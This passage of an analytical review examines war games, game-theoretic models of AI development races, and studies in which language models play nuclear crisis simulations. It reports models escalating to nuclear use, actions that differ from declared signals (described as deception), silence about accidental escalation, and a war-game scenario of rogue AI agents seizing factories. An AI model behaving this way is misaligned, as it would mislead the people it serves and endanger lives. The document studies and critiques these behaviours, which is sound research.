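Repeating an exercise with different people helps show whether a result reflects one group's habits or something more general. If only half of all groups would raise a particular issue, four groups in a row would still raise it one time in 16. With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, that falls to about one time in 1,000. So an issue that comes up in all ten runs is very probably one that most groups of this kind would raise in this scenario.

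How far the results of Robot Insurgency apply to officials depends on who played. The 50 players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The first run had two officials among 14 players, the second had three among 13, and the third had one among 12, nine of whom were junior analysts.

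All four groups got stuck on attribution, including the one made up of officials and the one made up mostly of junior analysts, so that concern doesn't depend on having served in government. But the report doesn't specify which group noticed that the telephone networks would be compromised, or which two discussed the public. If the officials spotted the telephone problem and the analysts missed it, experience matters and RAND should recruit more officials, whereas the reverse should worry the government. RAND could answer this without naming anyone by publishing the issues each group raised.

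The players also weren't a random sample. RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI or national security, then invited others recommended by its own experts and by people already invited. People found this way are likely to know one another's arguments and to take AGI seriously. A real Principals Committee would include cabinet members who had never thought about a rogue AI before the crisis. The European exercises, with 45 to 60 senior officials in three countries, came closer to the people who would make the decisions, though these officials too were playing cabinet members rather than deciding as ministers. The same six issues dominated all three sessions, including how to recognise that a series of cyberattacks has become a national crisis.

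Running a game more times can't correct a mistake in its briefing. More runs of Robot Insurgency would teach RAND how Americans respond to silent AI agents that take over factories, but not whether real agents would stay silent or try to take over factories. Better evidence on that comes from experiments on AI systems and from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

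The same limit applies to China. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing, which is decent evidence that American officials and analysts would value one, but not that Beijing would answer. RAND could partly address this by putting a second team, made up of people who have studied or negotiated with the Chinese government, in another room, giving it the same attack, and letting the second turn depend on what both teams had done. The second team could then refuse the American players' requests for help. The exercise would take longer and need a referee, and its runs would be harder to compare. RAND would also have to allow for the weakness of Proud Prophet, where Americans played the Soviet side.

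## Mathematical and agent-based models of an AI race

Unlike RAND's exercises, a mathematical model of an AI race needs no human players and has no facilitator who could influence the result. Anyone who works through the formulas gets the same answer, and it takes only minutes to change one assumption and check whether the result still holds.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

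A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the risk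 rises to 80 per cent.

A higher maximum makes skill matter more than cutting corners, so the race gets safer. The table shows the chance of disaster, in per cent, calculated from the formulas with a maximum of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
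| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

More teams and more enmity predictably raise the risk of disaster, but, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge of capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and it cuts safety just enough to leave the runner-up no reason to compete. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when a race is close, so they can't cut safety in response.

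Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster, contrary to the general rule, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. AI companies now publish test results for their new models, so the version of the model that assumes ignorance fits less well. A war game could test the model's prediction that teams neglect safety more when they know every team's research level. Half the groups would play Intelligence Rising with these levels on display, and half with them hidden.

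### Companies that copy whoever does well

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the perfectly calculating teams with companies that imitate one another. Companies race in pairs, and in each round a company either follows safety procedures or skips them. The worked example below uses values from their paper:

- **Speed:** skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds.
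- **Prize:** the company that finishes first gets 10,000, and companies that tie share it.
- **Sales:** the companies share sales worth 4 in each round, and following safety procedures costs 1.
- **Disaster:** a company that always skips safety has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything it earned. Skipping safety half the time halves this risk.
- **Detection:** inspectors have a 50 per cent chance per round of catching a company that skips safety, which then earns nothing in that round.

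A company has one of three strategies. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then doing whatever its rival did in the previous round. Here is what a company that never changes its behaviour earns per round, on average:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe company | 60.5 | 30.6 |

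Two safe companies split the prize, so each earns 50 a round from it, plus a profit of 1 on sales. An unsafe company with a safe rival wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time a safe company would need. It earns 150 a round from the prize, plus 1.2 from sales, but has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the money. Being unsafe pays better whatever the rival does, but both companies would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

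The model then has a population of 100 companies. From time to time, one company compares its average earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. It is more likely to do so the more the other earns. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random.

Suppose 99 companies are safe and one has just tried being unsafe. The unsafe company earns 60.5 a round, while the others earn about 50.5. At the paper's setting for how strongly earnings matter, a safe company that compares itself with the unsafe one switches 73 per cent of the time. Once half the companies are unsafe, the safe ones average 26 and the unsafe ones 46, and this wider gap raises the chance of switching to 88 per cent. Eventually, all 100 companies are likely to be unsafe and earning 30.6 each, down from 51 at the start. No company wanted this outcome and no rule prescribes it, as with the clustering on Schelling's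 street.

### Where safety is best for all and unsafe play still spreads

When the prize is much larger than the sales made during the race, the outcome depends on two thresholds for the risk of disaster, both determined by the speed advantage, *s*.

Two unsafe companies finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their earnings only if they avoid disaster. Both companies are therefore better off being safe when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*.

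Two companies that are both safe or both unsafe split the prize equally, but an unsafe company takes all of it from a safe rival. Against one rival of each kind, an unsafe company therefore wins three times as much in total as a safe one, and does so *s* times as fast. Safe strategies have the advantage, and so tend to spread, only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, the companies all skip safety, and doing so is best for them. Above 78 per cent, safety spreads and is best for all of them. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the "dilemma zone", because there the companies would be better off safe but imitation leads them to skip safety. The example, with its 60 per cent risk, lies in this zone. Han and colleagues recommend regulation there and warn that it would do no good above the zone and could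 do harm below it.

In the dilemma zone, up to a risk of about 67 per cent, a lone unsafe company earns more than the safe companies around it, so others copy it. At 70 per cent, it would earn about 45 while they earn 51, so a safe population would tend to stay safe. An unsafe population would be even harder to change, because a lone safe company earns 1.8 while the others earn 23. A government might therefore have to enforce safety permanently at a risk of 60 per cent, but at 70 per cent it might only need to get every company to be safe once.

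The zone widens with more competitors. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. Conditional safety barely helps, although similar strategies sustain cooperation in many repeated games. The unsafe company gains half a step in the first round, and a company that then copies it never closes that gap, so the unsafe company finishes first and takes the whole prize.

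Inspections hardly matter in a short race either, but this is because the penalty is tiny compared with the prize. A company that is caught loses only one round's sales, while the prize is worth 150 a round. Suppose an unsafe company instead had a 50 per cent chance of losing the prize, and nobody else received it. At a disaster risk of 60 per cent, the company would then keep the prize only 20 per cent of the time. That is equivalent to a disaster risk of 80 per cent, which is just enough for safety to spread.

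In a very long race, sales matter more than the prize, speed stops mattering, and detection becomes important. Without inspections, safety is best for the companies only if the risk exceeds 50 per cent, but conditionally safe companies have the advantage over unsafe ones once it exceeds 25 per cent. When the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent, the companies are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage them to take risks.

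That conclusion rests on a narrow definition of "welfare" as the companies' average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the rival company, but neither version counts losses to anyone outside the race. If skipping safety doubles a company's speed, a 49 per cent chance of disaster falls in what they call the "innovation zone", where regulation would be a mistake by this measure. This might be reasonable for a failed product, but it is absurd for a disaster that kills bystanders. A model that counted their losses would have a much lower threshold for regulation.

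Imitation also takes time, because a strategy spreads when companies see who won earlier races and copy the winners. If the prize is transformative AI, there may be only one race, and the few companies in it may think ahead instead of copying. The model is better suited to a long series of smaller contests, such as successive releases of AI systems.

### Two countries and a prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose once whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect the risks.

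Suppose the country that builds AGI first gets 100 and the other gets 40. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has only a 20 per cent chance. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff from 70 to 88, a gain of 18. However, if either country accelerates, the extra danger lowers both payoffs. If the reduction is less than 18, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is more than 18, each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, since trust depends on seeing what the other side is doing.

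In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because in the model the full cost applies as soon as one country accelerates, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues say that future work could change this assumption. In the example, if joining in added more than 18 to the cost, a country would hold back even against an accelerating rival.

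In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, each country can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently, provided that mutual restraint brings better returns before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the threat is much weaker, because there may be no later round to carry it out in.

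*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, each of which worsens the rivalry. The final version includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others, which could make it worthwhile to cooperate on nonproliferation.

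Repetition worsens the rivalry in Root's paper but can sustain restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The difference may come from the moves each model allows. A threat of punishment works only if the victim will still be able to punish, and sabotage or a first strike might prevent that. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model can only speed up. In both papers, a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible, but the modeller chooses how large the danger is, and governments disagree about its size.

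### Putting dates on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race take 18 months to cover this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the single pace that maximised their joint gain, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

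Companies in this model race for two reasons. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each considers only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. If Gan removes the prize first, over 90 per cent of the difference in risk disappears. The result depends on the order of removal, and the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference when averaged over both orders. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, that average falls to 44 per cent.

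In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its findings immediately. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge because the two models deal with different kinds of openness. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how close their rivals are but can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas companies in Gan's can't get ahead because rivals receive each discovery as soon as it is made. Gan concedes that real releases come late and leave things out, so a policy of partial openness could show companies that the race is close without removing their incentive to win it.

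The models also differ on whether safety slows a company down. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, one choice sets both safety and speed, so enforcing safety automatically slows the race. Gan treats them as separate uses of computing power. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, but that result follows from treating safety and speed as separate, so the model can't show whether the real accord slows the race.

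Going slower may not be safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that with unlimited research time the chance of a safe AGI approaches certainty, so waiting always helps. In Gan's model, slowing down can also raise the risk, because the company spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Slowing down lowers the risk in Gan's main case only because safety researchers learn fast enough. In that case, a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

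### What human players add

The 100 companies in Han and colleagues' example form an agent-based model. Researchers can calculate its long-run behaviour exactly or simulate thousands of runs at almost no cost. They can also test a different penalty for cheating by changing one number. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games, and nobody can rerun those games with a different penalty.

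But each of these companies can only take the actions on its list. Players of Intelligence Rising stole research, nationalised companies and made treaties they meant to break. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging two teams would reduce the risk, and they recommend encouraging mergers, but no team can propose one. A game with human players can show whether anyone would offer a merger, what they would want in return and who would try to stop it.

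Modellers can add actors and moves to earlier models. The 2019 model represented inspectors only as a probability. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) has separate populations of users, developers, regulators and commentators, and the commentators can investigate developers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users decide repeatedly how closely to monitor an AI company, where earlier models treated trust as a single decision to adopt its product. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models make the choices, and the results may depend on which language model is used. Each addition makes the simulation more detailed but also requires modellers to supply more parameter values.

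### What calibration would require

Calibrating a model means setting its numbers so that it reproduces real events, then checking it against other real events. To calibrate Han and colleagues' model, a researcher would need to know how much faster companies develop AI when they skip safety work, how often skipping it ends in disaster, how often inspectors catch them, and how much the winner gains. The researcher would also need evidence that companies copy successful rivals, and several finished races to compare with the model's results.

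Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get, but their model's advice can reverse depending on the missing numbers. Suppose the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If skipping safety makes a company 1.2 times as fast, the dilemma zone covers risks from 17 to 72 per cent, and the government should regulate. If it makes the company twice as fast, the zone starts at 50 per cent, and regulation would supposedly do harm.

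Gan calls the model calibrated, but it contains few measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the speed at which safety researchers learn all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and adjusts the strength of competition until they do. Of the two periods, only the 69 months is therefore a result of the model. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The fit also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then makes the companies choose the assumed research share.

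Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence about behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a short version of the race. Unsafe moves were again 1.5 times as fast, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that cautious people would play more safely than bold ones. The data supported neither prediction.

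The 338 participants were more likely to skip safety after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. These patterns came from further analysis after the original predictions had failed, so they should be tested again with new players.

They then fitted an evolutionary model to the results, adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. The model fit best with a lot of random behaviour and only a very weak tendency to copy whoever earned more. Imitation of success, which drives the original model, may therefore explain little of what these people did. The fit is modest evidence, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data and had only three levels of risk to match. Using language models as players wouldn't remove the need for such experiments, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that different models play the same race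 differently, and that equivalent descriptions of the game can change how they play.

People risking a small payment in an experiment may not behave like the board of an AI company, so the companies' records would be better evidence. A company knows how many weeks its safety tests delayed each release and how much of its computing power goes into research. Auditors could collect these figures without revealing how the AI models work, and modellers could then estimate the speed advantage instead of assuming it. The probability of disaster would still be a guess, because no race to transformative AI has finished.

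## Language models as players in nuclear crisis games

Like a mathematical model, a game between language models can be run hundreds of times in hours. The models also write out a reason for every move. Researchers have often used such games to study nuclear crises. In the most quoted result, the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Researchers disagree about whether this was due to the models or the games.

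### Eight countries, one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a 14-day crisis among eight fictional countries, with one language model playing all eight in each run. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each country had a short history and goals loosely based on a real state, so some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day, the model wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate language model summarised the consequences. The researchers told the models playing the countries that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

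The researchers ran each simulation ten times and scored each action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict. The countries tended to arm against one another, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

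GPT-4-Base escalated the most. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that it was the only one of the five models without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Rivera and colleagues had expected it to behave less safely and reported its results separately, because companies don't normally release such models to the public.

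In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37 per country. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score to 2.76. Making the model's choice of words less random instead reduced it to 3.33. The model took about six nuclear actions in ten games with the original instructions and none with the added words.

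Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result better supports the narrower claim that the score reflects both the model and its instructions. If 50 words can cut the score by more than half, a different 50 could presumably raise it. The game also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so nobody knows what they gave up by showing restraint.

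None of these runs shows how people would have played. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) therefore compared language models with national security experts (107 in the published version) in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The experts faced the same pressure to act, so that pressure alone can't explain a difference between them and the models.

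*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the result by saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. The comparison used models that are now several generations old.

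### Payne's 21 crises

Payne, of King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then produced a signal declaring what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time and received the other's signal and action only afterwards. They picked from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models received a description of each option but not its number.

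| Type of move | Options | Hidden value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | Send all forces back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Impose sanctions, or launch a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Test a weapon, or strike a military target |
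| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Make several tactical strikes, or threaten cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, scored at 450 or more. In 76 per cent, a side threatened strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

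The models differed a lot. Some games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, while the others could run for 40.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the tactical threshold (% of games) | 64 | 86 | 79 |
| Action matched signal (% of turns) | 75 | 72 | 50 |

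Claude escalated steadily in games with and without a deadline but never went beyond threatening cities. Gemini was erratic and described its unpredictability as an advantage. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. When it played itself, the two sides went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, in the only game that never reached the tactical threshold.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. The wins alone are weak evidence of a change, since a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Its moves show the change more clearly, as it crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides when it played itself) and in all eight with one. But the deadline games also had different stories, some of which threatened the player with annihilation, and Payne concedes that the design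 can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Playing each story with and without a deadline would separate them.

### Stated intentions and actual moves

Payne argues that Claude was cunning because it built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions with values below 200 matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled.

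Some of this pattern comes from how Payne measured a match. Payne counted an action as matching if it was within about 50 points of the signal. Conventional options are usually 10 points apart, so a model could announce economic sanctions, carry out border raids and still match. Above 175, neighbouring options are mostly 100 points or more apart, so a difference of one step counted as a mismatch. Grouping turns by action also makes the highest moves more likely to exceed their signals, because few signals could be higher. Over all its turns, Claude exceeded its signal 18 per cent of the time and fell short of it 11 per cent, so the imbalance remains but is much smaller. Counting steps on the ladder instead of points would give a fairer comparison.

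One of the paper's main examples of deception is also weaker than it looks. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 signalled a tactical nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, but an accident turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war.

The models' silence about accidents was a more convincing example of emergent behaviour, because no rule required it. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The side that had one knew about it, but its opponent saw only the harsher move. The instructions prompted the models to consider saying something, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. This made the game more dangerous, because opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

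### What the rules contributed

In Payne's game, the side with the more escalatory move gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points wins the game. A player that makes a concession while its opponent attacks therefore loses territory immediately. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight de-escalation options. Payne finds this alarming, and it may be, but a sensible human player might also have avoided those options under these rules.

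Another rule rewards the first nuclear strike. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gains no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. Using a small weapon therefore makes a later threat more valuable. Payne wanted strategic threats to become credible only through action. The models couldn't see the underlying values, but they could see how territory shifted after each turn.

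The stories add more pressure. One warns that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and others that backing down will lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that these scenarios were extreme and that the researchers hadn't used the companies' top-tier models.

The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how often a model chose to use a weapon. The ladder puts threats against cities, at 850 and 950, above actual strikes, at 450. If the figure counts every move at 450 or above, as its label suggests, it includes games in which a side only threatened. Strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times, so the number of games with actual use could be as low as 17, or 81 per cent. An accident could also turn a nuclear test into a strike that the model did not choose. Counting the deliberate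 strikes in Payne's published data would settle this.

Even so, the models must also have affected how far the games escalated, because results differed under the same rules. In the same scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

### Training text or game objectives

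Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn from a distorted record. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but uncertain.

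Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the studies by Rivera and Lamparth, had suggested much the same. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the general who accused the organisers of SIGMA of rigging their game. She added that nobody really knew why.

Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the idea that RLHF makes models escalate. Payne's hypothesis is nearly the opposite, that RLHF restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame the restraint. GPT-4-Base's behaviour fits Payne's hypothesis better, though it is only one model.

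League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from how the game is set up. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had language models play Red and Blue, nuclear-armed neighbours with a long border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and could propose any move. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

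League and Dawson conclude that escalation may depend on the objectives a game sets rather than on the model's disposition. They acknowledge that three versions with a few runs each can't establish this. Chance could account for some of the difference. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players chose from a menu, and their scenarios gave them goals. Either difference could explain why League and Dawson saw so much restraint at first.

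More runs of the same three versions wouldn't settle the disagreement either. Suppose Red used nuclear weapons in every run with the explicit objective and in none without it. The objective would then clearly matter in that game, but it was only to win the dispute, and the model still had to choose how. Panda and Reddie could say that it chose nuclear weapons because its training text is full of nuclear coercion, and both explanations could be true.

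### An experiment that could separate them

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. It would compare four versions of the game, varying whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether the game gives them a goal. The percentages below, which give the share of runs with nuclear use, are invented.

| | Players set their own goals | Game sets the goals |
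|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | 5 | 60 |
| Players choose from a menu | 10 | 65 |

Here the goal would raise nuclear use by 55 points, and the menu would raise it by only 5. If both numbers in the bottom row were high and both in the top row were low, the menu would be the main cause. If only the bottom right number were high, high nuclear use would require both the goal and the menu. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs split equally, a difference of about 11 points between games with and without a set goal would be statistically significant, even at the least favorable rate of nuclear use.

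A useful additional version would give players the goal of ending the crisis without a war. If they then used nuclear weapons less often than players who set their own goals, that would show that the kind of goal matters, not just whether players have one.

This experiment varies the game's design but keeps the training text the same in all four versions. To test the effects of both, researchers could take a model with public weights and train one copy further on writing about restraint and ending wars, and another on an equal amount of conventional deterrence theory. Both copies would then play all four versions. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, the first copy should escalate less under the same rules and goals. Similar behavior from the two copies would count against the explanation, although a little extra training might be too weak to overcome the effects of the original training.

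*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) keeps the rules of the game the same and varies only the language of the prompt. A model advises a country in a struggle over a fictional resource against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. The first nine rounds are fixed, so the model makes a single decision in the last one. According to Jensen and colleagues, switching the language of reasoning from English to Japanese made some models much less likely to advise a nuclear attack.

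The game's design can't explain that difference, because it is the same in both languages. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from English writing, which would fit Panda and Reddie's explanation. But companies may also train models for safety differently in each language, so the result doesn't show that the writing causes the difference.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

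Jensen and colleagues replaced long games with many short questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advises and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

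For escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

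Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, while this figure is a share of decisions, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. A chance of about 9 per cent per move would raise that to 95 per cent.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, which helps to explain the remaining gap. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet it crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline. The model's training can't account for this difference, so something in the set-up must. Jensen and colleagues also tested sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. These raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options by only about 4 percentage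 points, so alarming language alone probably doesn't explain its behaviour in Payne's game. The deadline, the territory rule and the opponent's moves are more likely explanations.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the question did. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models' explanations sometimes referred to them. A model's behaviour on one subject also didn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

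The models often changed their answers when only the order of the options changed. A model gave the same answer all five times on just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. A single run can therefore be badly misleading about a model's behaviour.

The benchmark has neither a live opponent nor human answers for comparison. Its fixed options also leave out some moves. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them.

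### A thousand runs of one model

Because the same model can give different answers, researchers need many runs to learn how it usually behaves. But more runs can't make its usual behaviour more like anyone else's. League and Dawson compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times while the butcher rests a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

Suppose groups of real officials would use nuclear weapons in 5 per cent of runs of a crisis game, and a model does so in 40 per cent. After 100 runs, a researcher could estimate that the model's rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, and after 1,000 runs, between 37 and 43 per cent. More runs bring the estimate closer to 40 per cent rather than 5, because every run repeats the model's bias. Groups of people have different biases, some of which cancel out when researchers average over many groups, but biases that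 all the players share do not.

League and Dawson saw an extreme case in a set of games about the Napoleonic wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record instead of responding to the situation. More runs would produce the same result, and a researcher who looked only at the totals might mistake it for a robust finding about French strategy.

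Comparing several models can reveal a bias that only one of them has, because its results will differ from the others', but it can't reveal a bias they all have. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training text, eight models from eight companies could share a bias, because their developers probably trained them on many of the same books and articles.

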